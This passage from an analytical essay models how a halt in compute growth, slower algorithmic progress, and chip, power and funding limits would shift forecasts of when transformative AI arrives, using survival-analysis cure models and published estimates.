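If only spending on compute stops growing, compute itself can still grow as long as it keeps getting cheaper. According to Wiblin, the cost of a given amount of compute has fallen by about 30% a year on average over the last ten years. At that rate, a constant budget buys 1.43 times as much compute each year, an increase of 0.15 orders of magnitude. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a bear case my predictions regarding ai progress* expects this milder slowdown, with growth falling around 2030 to the rate at which chips improve. Even this growth isn't guaranteed. Wiblin points out that the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% in about half a year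 because demand for AI outran the supply of chips.

| After year 4 | Density just after | Median | 90th percentile | Chance by year 10 | Chance by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stops | 12.0% a year | 5.0 years | 13.9 years | 81% | 96% |
| Spending stops growing, chips get cheaper | 6.7% a year | 5.8 years | 22 years | 68% | 88% |
| Compute stops growing | 4.8% a year | 6.5 years | 29 years | 62% | 82% |
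| Compute and algorithms both stop | 0 | none | none | 39% | 39% |

The median moves much less than the 90th percentile because half of the probability lies within the first 5 orders of magnitude and developers cover 4 of them before the stop. If the stop came after two years instead, the median would be 9.5 years. A forecaster can mostly ignore the stop only if they think the milestone is close.

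The size of the drop depends on how much of the growth came from compute. Here compute supplies 60% of the growth, so the density falls by 60%. With Cotra's original figure for algorithms, 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, compute would supply 85% of the growth and the density would fall by 85%. With Epoch AI's best guess of a full order of magnitude a year from better software, the density would fall by only 38%. People who disagree about how much past progress came from algorithms therefore disagree about the size of the drop, even if they agree on when compute will stop growing and on everything before then.

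Whether compute growth stops suddenly or gradually makes little difference to the forecast. If growth falls steadily from 0.6 orders of magnitude a year to zero between year 2 and year 6, developers gain 2.4 orders of magnitude from compute, the same as when growth ends suddenly in year 4. The two forecasts are identical from year 6 onwards, with the same median of 6.5 years and the same 90th percentile. Between years 2 and 6, the curve for the gradual stop slopes down instead of dropping abruptly in year 4, and the chance of arrival by year 4 is 35% instead of 39%. Todd's objection that progress will slow gradually is probably right, but it affects only the shape of the curve during the transition.

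### Is the result lognormal?

Patel describes AGI timelines as "very lognormal", but a lognormal curve over dates is smooth, and his argument implies a sudden drop. In the base example, the density falls by 60% at once when compute growth stops. Without a stop, it never falls by more than about 20% from one year to the next.

A lognormal curve fits the slowdown forecast poorly. Matching the forecast's median of 6.5 years and its 39% chance of arrival by year 4 requires a log-spread of 1.74, more than twice the original 0.8. The resulting curve has a 10th percentile of 0.7 years and a 90th of about 60, compared with 1.8 and 29 in the forecast, so it puts far too much probability on the next few months and on the second half of the century.

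Patel may have meant only that the curve peaks early and has a long right tail, which is true of both shapes. His view also makes sense if the lognormal applies to the distance rather than the date. The calculation above assumes this, and it gives a lognormal curve until compute growth stops and a stretched-out piece of the same curve afterwards.

### When everything stops

In the last row of the table, algorithms stop improving as well. The milestone then has a 39% chance of arriving within four years and a 61% chance of never arriving, so the forecast has no median.

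If a forecaster learns that progress will end in year 4, it would be a mistake to cut the curve off there and scale up what is left until the area under it is 100% again. This divides the density by 0.39, which raises the peak from 14% a year to 36% and moves the median from 5 years to 2.5. The forecast then has AI arriving sooner, even though the end of progress makes it less likely to arrive.

An earlier stop makes the error worse. If all progress stops after two years, the chance that AI arrives at all is only 13%, but the rescaled curve has a median of 1.5 years. That curve is a valid forecast of when AI arrives if it arrives before the stop, but presenting it as an unconditional forecast is an error. Similarly, if four of ten experts give a date and the other six say "never", the median of the four dates isn't the median of the group. Someone who hears "this decade or bust" and remembers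 only "this decade" makes a similar mistake.

Medical statisticians have a standard way of avoiding this problem. Some cancer patients relapse after treatment, and others never do, however long their doctors follow them. An ordinary survival model assumes that every patient eventually relapses. A cure model gives a positive probability to an infinite waiting time. The most prominent version is the mixture cure model, which *Laplacian-P-splines for Bayesian inference in the mixture cure model* (2021) traces back to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. In the notation of *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), the formula is

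S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t),

where S(t) is the share of all patients who haven't relapsed by time t, p is the share who can relapse at all, and S_u(t) is the share of *those* patients who haven't relapsed yet. As t grows, S_u falls to zero, but S falls only to 1 − p. Statisticians call a distribution of this kind improper, because its total probability over finite dates is less than 100%.

In the example, p is 39%, and the rescaled curve describes only the cases in which AI arrives. The rescaling error is to leave p out of the formula. *The standard cure model with a linear hazard* (2020) makes the same distinction for patients, applying the ordinary survival function only to those who are susceptible and a different one to the whole population.

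A forecaster can use the formula but can't estimate p the way doctors do. Doctors follow enough patients for long enough that the share without a relapse stops falling, and the level of that plateau is their estimate of the cured share. *A parametric mixture cure rate model with competing risks* (2026) notes that researchers commonly look for such long-term survivors with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a curve of the share of patients who haven't yet had the event. AI arrives once or not at all, so nobody can observe a plateau. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* warns that cure models are best at describing proportions in a population and shouldn't be used to classify individuals, and the AI forecaster has only one individual. The forecaster therefore has to choose p by judgement or, as in the example, derive it from assumptions about the distance and the stop.

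*Joint Modeling of Longitudinal Measurements and Time-to-event Outcomes Using BUGS* (2024) names a second family, the promotion time cure model. In a mixture cure model, one of two groups was never going to have the event. In a promotion time model, everyone starts out at risk, but the hazard fades so quickly that its total over all time, H, is finite. The share who never have the event is then e^(−H). In the AI example, the hazards of the first four years add up to 0.495, and e^(−0.495) is 61%.

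The two families correspond to different reasons for thinking transformative AI may never arrive. Someone who thinks it may be impossible has in mind a mixture of worlds, in some of which no amount of progress would be enough. Someone who thinks money and ideas will run out has in mind a hazard that fades to zero even though the milestone was reachable. The curves can look the same, but only the second person should expect the chance of arrival to recover if growth resumes. In the example, if compute and algorithms both started growing again in year 10 at their old rates, the hazard would return immediately to 20% a year.

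### Why algorithms matter more after the stop

With the three algorithmic rates in the previous section (0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 orders of magnitude a year), the fastest total speed was only 1.75 times the slowest while compute was growing. Once compute stops growing, all of the growth comes from algorithms, and the fastest total speed is four times the slowest. In the table, each rate applies from the start and compute stops growing in year 4.

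| Algorithmic progress per year | Median without a stop | Median with a stop | 90th percentile without a stop | 90th percentile with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 years | 13 years | 17 years | 58 years |
| 0.4 | 5.0 years | 6.5 years | 13.9 years | 29 years |
| 0.8 | 3.6 years | 3.6 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| Equal weight on all three | 4.8 years | 6.0 years | 14.0 years | 35 years |

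At the fastest rate of algorithmic progress, the stop doesn't change the median, because developers have covered 5.6 orders of magnitude by year 4 and are past the halfway point. At the slowest rate, they have covered only 3.2 and need nine more years to cover the 1.8 left before the halfway point. Slow algorithmic progress delays the median both by leaving more orders of magnitude to cover when compute growth stops and by making them take longer to cover.

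The bottom row shows how a stop in compute growth affects the forecast of someone who doesn't know the rate of algorithmic progress. Compared with a known rate of 0.4, uncertainty about the rate moves the 90th percentile by about a month if compute growth continues and by about six years, from 29 to 35, if it stops. The stop raises the log-spread of the speed from 0.23 to 0.57, which is no longer small next to the 0.8 for the distance.

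A forecaster who expects compute growth to end soon should therefore put much more effort into estimating the rate of algorithmic progress than one who doesn't. The three rates in the table are also based on the assumption that algorithms will keep improving as fast without new compute as they did with it. Patel and Todd both doubt this. If they are right, the rates should be lower after compute growth stops, and the late dates in the table are too early.

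### When the stop date is uncertain

The examples so far use a known stop date, but real forecasters don't know when compute growth will stop. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to stop in year 2, 4, 6 or 8, and that algorithmic progress continues at 0.4. The forecast is then the average of four slowdown curves, each dropping in a different year.

| Year of possible stop | Density just before | Density just after | Fall |
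|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.9% a year | 11.0% a year | 15% |
| 4 | 10.4% a year | 8.6% a year | 17% |
| 6 | 6.4% a year | 5.1% a year | 19% |
| 8 | 4.0% a year | 3.2% a year | 20% |

The curve has four falls of 15% to 20% instead of one fall of 60%, because only one of the four scenarios changes at each date. It has steps only because the example allows four dates. If compute growth could stop on any day between year 1 and year 9, the curve would have no steps.

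Averaging the scenarios smooths out their sudden drops, but the drops still reduce the chance of arrival by year 10 to 65%, compared with 81% if compute never stops growing. The median is 6 years and the 90th percentile is about 28, close to the figures when growth is certain to stop in year 4. A smooth published curve may therefore be an average of scenarios that each contain a sudden drop.

The scenarios may all be complete cutoffs. If algorithms in the example stop improving when compute stops growing, the chance of arrival is 13%, 39%, 59% or 72%, depending on which of the four stop dates is correct. The average is 46%, which is below 50%, so this forecast has no median. Each of its steps is still smaller than the single cliff.

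Statisticians have a name for the situation in which two events race each other and the first to happen rules out the other: competing risks. In medicine, a patient who dies of a heart attack can't relapse afterwards. The 2026 paper on this subject, *A parametric mixture cure rate model with competing risks*, combines it with a cure model. Applied to AI, the competing event is a stop to all progress. Suppose that arrival happens at a rate of 10% a year for as long as progress continues, and that progress ends for good at a rate of 5% a year. Arrival comes first in 10 ÷ (10 + 5), or two thirds, of cases. The density at year t is

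10% × e^(−0.15t),

which is a perfectly smooth curve with no trace of a stop in it. The no-arrival share is one third.

The possibility of a stop does make the hazard fall over time. An observer who knows that AI hasn't arrived, but can't tell whether progress has ended, should put the hazard at 10% a year at the start, 4.6% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty, because a longer wait makes it more likely that progress has already stopped. In practice, people would notice if AI companies stopped buying chips, and could then use the curve for the scenario they were in instead of the average. The medical comparison is also too pessimistic for Patel's scenario, in which an end to compute growth lowers the chance of arrival without ruling it out.

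All these averages are calculated as if the stop date were unrelated to the distance, but there is good reason to doubt that. Todd saw the next few years as a race in which AI has to earn enough to fund its next round of training before the cost becomes too high. AI that is close to the milestone is more useful and earns more, so growth is more likely to stop in worlds where the milestone is far away. In an extreme version, compute stops growing in year 4 only if the distance is more than 8 orders of magnitude, which has a probability of 28%. The stop then delays AI only in worlds where it would have arrived after year 8 anyway, so the forecast is unchanged until then and the median stays at 5 years.

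The commenter on *a bear case my predictions regarding ai progress* thinks commercial success makes little difference to the date, because growth at this pace takes exponentially more money and even a lot of extra revenue soon runs out. The example partly supports this. If compute grows fourfold a year while its price falls by 30%, spending has to grow 2.8-fold a year, and ten times as much revenue pays for only about 2.2 more years. But two years can matter a great deal when the milestone is near. Moving the stop from year 4 to year 6 raises the chance of arrival by year 10 from 62% to 70% and moves the median from 6.5 years to 5, the same as if compute never stopped growing.

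## Does algorithmic progress continue without more compute?

In most of the examples so far, algorithms keep improving at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after compute stops growing. Patel and Todd doubted that this would happen, and Todd pointed out that researchers need compute for their experiments. Some improvements also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so their benefit stops growing when training runs do.

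### A model in which research runs on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do if research depended on compute for experiments. They measured progress by METR's time horizon and started from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt = k × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and k is a constant. A higher λ means extra experimental compute speeds up research more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster as algorithms get better.

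Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments raise it, and past success lowers it. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate settles at the level where the two effects cancel out:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and his colleagues conclude that F is a power law, meaning that a given percentage increase in effective compute always produces the same percentage increase in the horizon. Their estimate of the exponent is 0.454, so ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

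growth of Y = 0.454 × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Everything in front of the growth of compute is a constant. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

The researchers checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so if the power law holds, each family's horizons should lie on a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. They estimated Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for starting levels (R² = 0.906).

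The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Llama models of every size are trained on the same text, which is too little data for the largest ones. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two families and some flattening remains. A bigger problem for the question of a compute stop is that the test checks only F, the link between effective compute and the horizon, and not the model's assumption that algorithmic progress needs experimental compute. The historical trend can't settle this either, because compute grew steadily throughout the period, so algorithms would have improved steadily whether or not they depended on it.

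The two possibilities give different forecasts only when compute growth changes. Suppose compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, the recent rate that Whitfill and his colleagues estimate. With their exponent, the time horizon would still double every 14 or 15 months, but according to their formula, it would stop growing.

### The projected delay

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported by The Information. Compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows down. Under these projections, AI would reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer because AI reaches any given horizon later at 80% than at 50%, so more of the progress has to happen in the slow period.

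If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer. In a version of the forecast that includes it, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two years late.

The model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more hardware. Its equations don't include research labour, so adding AI researchers can't speed up progress in the model. Whitfill and his colleagues say that their forecast holds only until such a feedback loop begins, if it ever does.

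The dates are also outdated, because they extend a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and METR's 2026 measurements are above that trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) mentions signs that the doubling time had already fallen to four months in 2024. With a faster trend, AI passes more milestones before compute growth slows, so the four-year delay for one-month tasks could shrink or disappear.

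The acceleration may also be a problem for the formula, under which horizon growth can accelerate only if compute growth does. Epoch AI notes that AI recently improved over a year in which training compute barely grew. But Whitfill's model uses all research and development compute, and final training runs are a small part of that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Total research compute could have grown quickly while training runs stayed about the same size.

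### When experimental compute is flat

Taken literally, the formula gives a cutoff distribution if compute stops growing, because the time horizon then stops growing too. But the formula describes only the rate that algorithmic progress eventually settles into. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition to that rate because it takes only months when compute is growing quickly, but the transition never ends when compute isn't growing at all.

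To see what happens instead, hold E constant in the second equation. The growth rate of A is now proportional to 1 ÷ A^β, so it falls only because A rises. Let g₀ be the growth rate when compute stops and set A to 1 at that moment. A^β then rises by the same amount, β × g₀, every year, and the growth rate t years after the stop is

g₀ / (1 + βg₀t).

Without more compute, algorithmic progress slows but never stops. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as growth "fizzling out". They report that it is normal in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort, and that historical studies of AI algorithms suggest the same pattern. These studies don't account for any help that AI gives to its own development.

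In the base example, g₀ is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.92 in the natural logarithms the formula uses. With β = 1, efficiency rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, from 1 at the stop to 1.92 after one year, 2.84 after two and 10.2 after ten. Developers therefore gain about one order of magnitude from algorithms in the first ten years, compared with four if the old rate had continued.

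The table applies this to the example in which compute stops growing in year 4. The figures are calculated from invented numbers and are not results from Whitfill's model.

| After year 4 | Distance covered by year 14 | Chance of arrival by year 14 | Hazard in year 14 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms both stop | 4.0 orders of magnitude | 39% | 0 | none |
| Compute stops, algorithms decline with β = 1 | 5.0 | 50% | 0.8% a year | 13.8 years |
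| Compute stops, algorithms continue at 0.4 | 8.0 | 72% | 7.5% a year | 6.5 years |
| Nothing stops | 14.0 | 90% | 16% a year | 5.0 years |

The result doesn't depend much on β. With β = 0.5 the chance of arrival by year 14 is 55%, and with β = 2 it is 46%. Whitfill and his colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which λ/β is about 0.95. If doubling research inputs doubles the pace of discovery (λ = 1), this implies a β close to 1.

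When compute stops growing, the density falls by the same amount whether algorithmic progress declines or continues at its old rate, and the two forecasts diverge afterwards. If progress declines, the hazard falls from 8% a year just after the stop to 0.8% a year ten years later, and a century after the stop the chance that AI has arrived is only 59%. Developers would in principle cover any distance eventually, but 8 orders of magnitude would take them more than 10,000 years. The curve therefore starts as a slowdown distribution but becomes almost indistinguishable from a cutoff distribution, with about a 40% chance, for practical purposes, that AI never arrives.

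### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

Algorithmic progress could slow even with unlimited experiments if its benefits depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods.

They were trying to explain a very large number. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho, had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and his colleagues took individual improvements out of a small modern model, most turned out to be worth less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the modern network design, came to a factor of only 7.9. (Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so adding up published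 improvements one by one can exaggerate progress.)

The missing gains appeared in experiments that varied the size of the models. Today's language models use the Transformer, a 2017 design that replaced the older LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If this trend extends to the large training runs of 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early form of the Transformer reduced the compute they needed by a factor of about 350.

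A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more data also saves more in larger training runs. By 2023, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. This correction and the change discussed above make up 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

What forecasters count as algorithmic progress depends on the architecture they use as a baseline. If developers train the same Transformer design every year while compute grows at its historical rate, the design seems to become 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient compared with an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who uses the LSTM as the baseline therefore counts some of the effect of growing compute as algorithmic progress, and that part of the progress ends as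 soon as compute stops growing.

If this accounts for half of the 0.4 orders of magnitude a year in the base example, the total speed falls from 1 to 0.2 instead of 0.4 when compute stops growing. The chance of arrival by year 14 is then 59% instead of 72%. If the remaining half also declines with β = 1, the chance is 47%.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have been worth less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. This adds little evidence, because the estimate draws heavily on Gundlach's results and the author claims no expertise in the subject.

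The weak point of the experiments is their small scale. Epoch AI puts the LSTM runs at under 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the estimate for 2023 is for a run of about 10²² FLOP, so the estimate depends on the trend holding over five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and his colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have made large LSTMs more competitive. They report that their two scale-dependent changes explain most of the gains even if the measured difference between the designs' trends is off by 25% either way.

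Ho's 2024 study had found almost no effect of this kind. It used statistical models in which the benefit of scale could change over time, and the estimated changes were very small. But it relied on data from past AI models, and compute and algorithms improved together over those years, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Gundlach's controlled comparison is better evidence that the effect exists, but the size of the effect in the largest training runs remains very uncertain.

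### Better data

The case that algorithmic progress depends on scale is weaker if most of the progress came from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest scale, 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, compared with a factor of 3.7 for better methods.

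Researchers can often test a change in data with small training runs, so it is more plausible that such progress would continue on a fixed supply of compute. Patel and Han cite a comment by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could do this work simply by trying things out.

Patel and Han's results also give reasons for caution. Most of the collections they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better selection from a fixed archive can get. Careful selection may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text. And since the experiment was small, it may have missed improvements in methods that help only at scale. Because of this limitation, which Patel and Han acknowledge, their result doesn't contradict Gundlach's.

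Neither experiment covers reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Patel and Han credit it with many of the gains of the past two years. The best evidence on whether algorithms need scale therefore leaves out an important part of recent progress.

### Can more researchers make up for missing compute?

Whitfill and his co-authors leave researchers out of their main model but add them in an appendix, as a second input that can partly replace experimental compute. Using estimates for OpenAI, including staff growth of 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

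Researchers matter more if compute stops growing completely, because they are the only input still growing. With the appendix's estimates and β = 1, the chance of arrival by year 14 in the base example rises from 50% to 57%. But growing 1.6-fold a year for ten years would make the workforce 110 times as large. No company could hire that many qualified people, so this growth would have to come from AI systems that do research.

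More research labour would help only if it can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, so extra researchers without extra compute achieve nothing. When it is high, one input can largely replace the other.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)*, by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimated this elasticity for leading AI companies and reached two opposite results. In their baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the best models, the elasticity was about zero. They had little data on research compute or wages, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

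The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If ideas that work in small models reliably work in large ones, a bigger or cleverer workforce can get more out of the same chips by choosing its experiments better. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, Gundlach's results suggest that an idea that looks mediocre in a small test could be very valuable in a large run.

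A stop in compute growth would partly ease this problem. If the largest training runs stop growing, full-scale experiments stop needing more compute, and a company with a fixed supply can run the same number every year. The estimate of zero comes from a period when these experiments needed more and more compute, so it may understate how much adding researchers could help after a stop.

Companies could also divide their compute differently. If final training runs use only 10% of research compute, a company with a fixed total could still make its largest run up to ten times bigger by giving up experiments. It could do this only once, and its algorithms would then improve more slowly.

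Direct evidence would have to come from the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though they expect this to be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.6-fold to 10-fold a year. The last column converts the central figures into orders of magnitude.

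| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold (1.49 to 1.65) | 0.20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to large runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.32 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Historical language models | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 0.48 |
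| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) | 0.54 |
| Ho and colleagues | A combined score from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 0.78 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.0 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest figure comes from small training runs and leaves out reinforcement learning, while Epoch AI's best guess includes all stages of training. That guess is also the least formal of the six, and its author, Anson Ho, says it might change from day to day.

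The intervals are wide for a different reason, which is that the estimate depends heavily on the family of models used to measure the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues measured how much capability rises with compute within a family of models that share the same methods, then attributed any remaining progress to algorithms. The Llama 2 models imply a gain of 4-fold a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20-fold, because extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so a larger share of progress was attributed to algorithms.

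The same method suggests that capabilities would keep rising at a little over half their recent pace if training compute were fixed. This assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before, which may not hold after a stop, because researchers had more and more compute for experiments during the years that the estimate covers. Ho and his colleagues also assume that gains don't depend on scale, because they had too little data to test this.

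All of these rates come from a period when compute was growing, so they don't show what would happen after that growth stopped. How much they matter depends on whether algorithmic progress needs more compute. The table shows the total gain from algorithms, in orders of magnitude, in the ten years after compute stops growing.

| Rate when compute stops | Gain if the rate continues | Gain if it declines with β = 1 |
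|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 a year | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 a year | 10.0 | 1.4 |

If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, raising the rate from 0.2 to 1.0 multiplies the ten-year gain by five. If progress slows, the same increase multiplies the gain by less than two, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. With a slowdown, even the highest rate yields a smaller gain than the lowest rate does without one. For the years after compute stops growing, a forecaster would therefore learn more from finding out whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute than from a better estimate of its current rate.

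## When could funding or compute growth stop, and how suddenly?

In the earlier examples, growth stopped in a fixed year for no stated reason. In practice, compute growth could end because industry can't build chips and power plants any faster, because investors stop paying, or because companies or governments deliberately halt AI development.

A physical limit slows compute growth gradually, since factories that can't expand keep producing. Investors can withdraw funding within months and come back years later. A deliberate halt can start overnight, and nobody knows in advance how long it will last.

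In the table, each cause takes effect at year 4 of the base example. With a physical limit, the contribution from compute falls evenly from 0.6 to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year over four years and stays there. With a loss of funding, the contribution from compute drops to zero for six years and then returns to 0.6. In the last row, all progress stops, including progress in algorithms, and the halt is equally likely to last three months, three years or thirty years.

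| From year 4 | Density just after | Median | Chance by year 10 | Chance by year 20 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stops | 12.0% a year | 5.0 years | 81% | 96% | 13.9 years |
| Physical limit | 12.0% a year | 5.1 years | 72% | 88% | 22 years |
| Loss of funding for six years | 4.8% a year | 6.5 years | 62% | 93% | 17.5 years |
| Halt of unknown length | 0 | 7.4 years | 62% | 76% | 38 years |

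The loss of funding and the halt give the same chance of arrival by year 10, but by year 20 the chances differ by 17 percentage points, because funding returned long before then while a third of the halts are still in force. When funding returns and compute starts growing again, the density jumps from 3.0% to 7.4% a year, which gives the funding-loss curve a second hump.

### Chips, power and construction times

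Chip production is still growing quickly, though more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI also finds that the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

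The leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply does. Their compute would then grow by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.6, or by 0.40 if supply grows 2.5-fold. This slowdown could happen without a shortage or crisis. To avoid it, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

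In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity the tightest constraint and chip manufacturing the next. Epoch AI projected in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so 9 gigawatts would now cost about $340 billion up front, less than half of what four technology companies plan to spend in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, expects growth to continue to the end of the decade, and lists investor sentiment, regulation, chips and energy as the most likely reasons for a slowdown before then.

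Larger compute projects take longer to complete. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company can rent chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Investors want to see the returns on one step before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay their decisions. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold (0.34 orders of magnitude) a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035 and reduce average growth to about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year.

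The size of this effect is uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. The essay allows that a tenfold increase might add only four months. The slowdown has not shown up in spending so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the essay.

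### Why a slowdown could come in two stages

If companies stop increasing their purchases of chips, the stock of chips keeps growing for years. Suppose purchases have grown 2.5-fold a year and a chip lasts five years, so most chips in use are new. If companies then buy the same amount of compute every year, the stock grows by 59% in the first year, 36% in the second, 24% in the third and 14% in the fourth. By then it has tripled. In the fifth year, companies retire as much compute as they buy, so the stock stops growing.

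Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, predicts roughly this pattern in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026). ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors.) Nesov expects the exponential growth of 2022 to 2027 to end around 2028, when AI chipmakers run short of skilled workers and of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. The stock of chips would keep growing, but more slowly, until about 2032, when retirements start to catch up with new production and growth slows more sharply.

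Commenters objected that Nvidia has planned faster chips and higher volumes until at least 2028, that Google and Chinese firms would fill any gap, and that TSMC, the main manufacturer, won't repeat the mistake that left it short of factory space in 2026 and 2027. Nesov answered that EUV machines limit production more than factories do. Transistors hardly shrink any more, and each new manufacturing process needs more EUV steps per wafer, so the computing power produced each year can't grow much faster than the number of machines.

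His argument fits the late 2020s better than the recent past. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the limits on AI chip production in 2025, rather than the processor silicon made with EUV machines. Memory's share of AI chip component costs has also grown from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. If manufacturers relieve those two shortages, silicon could well become the next one. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander expects a world compute bottleneck at about the same time, around 2028. The date therefore has some support, but the depth of the second slowdown depends on how fast the makers of EUV machines can expand, which the exchange in the comments didn't settle.

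Nesov's slowdown is also temporary. He expects AI that can run factories by 2032, then robots that build more robots, then a thousandfold increase in compute by 2044 to 2050. One commenter thought investors would fund mass production of robots earlier, before it was profitable. Nesov gives a 50% chance that runaway AI progress begins by 2032 and says that, without a ban or some other disruption, it won't begin after 2060. His forecast therefore has much of its probability before the slowdown, less during it, and more again in the 2040s.

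### How long can the money last?

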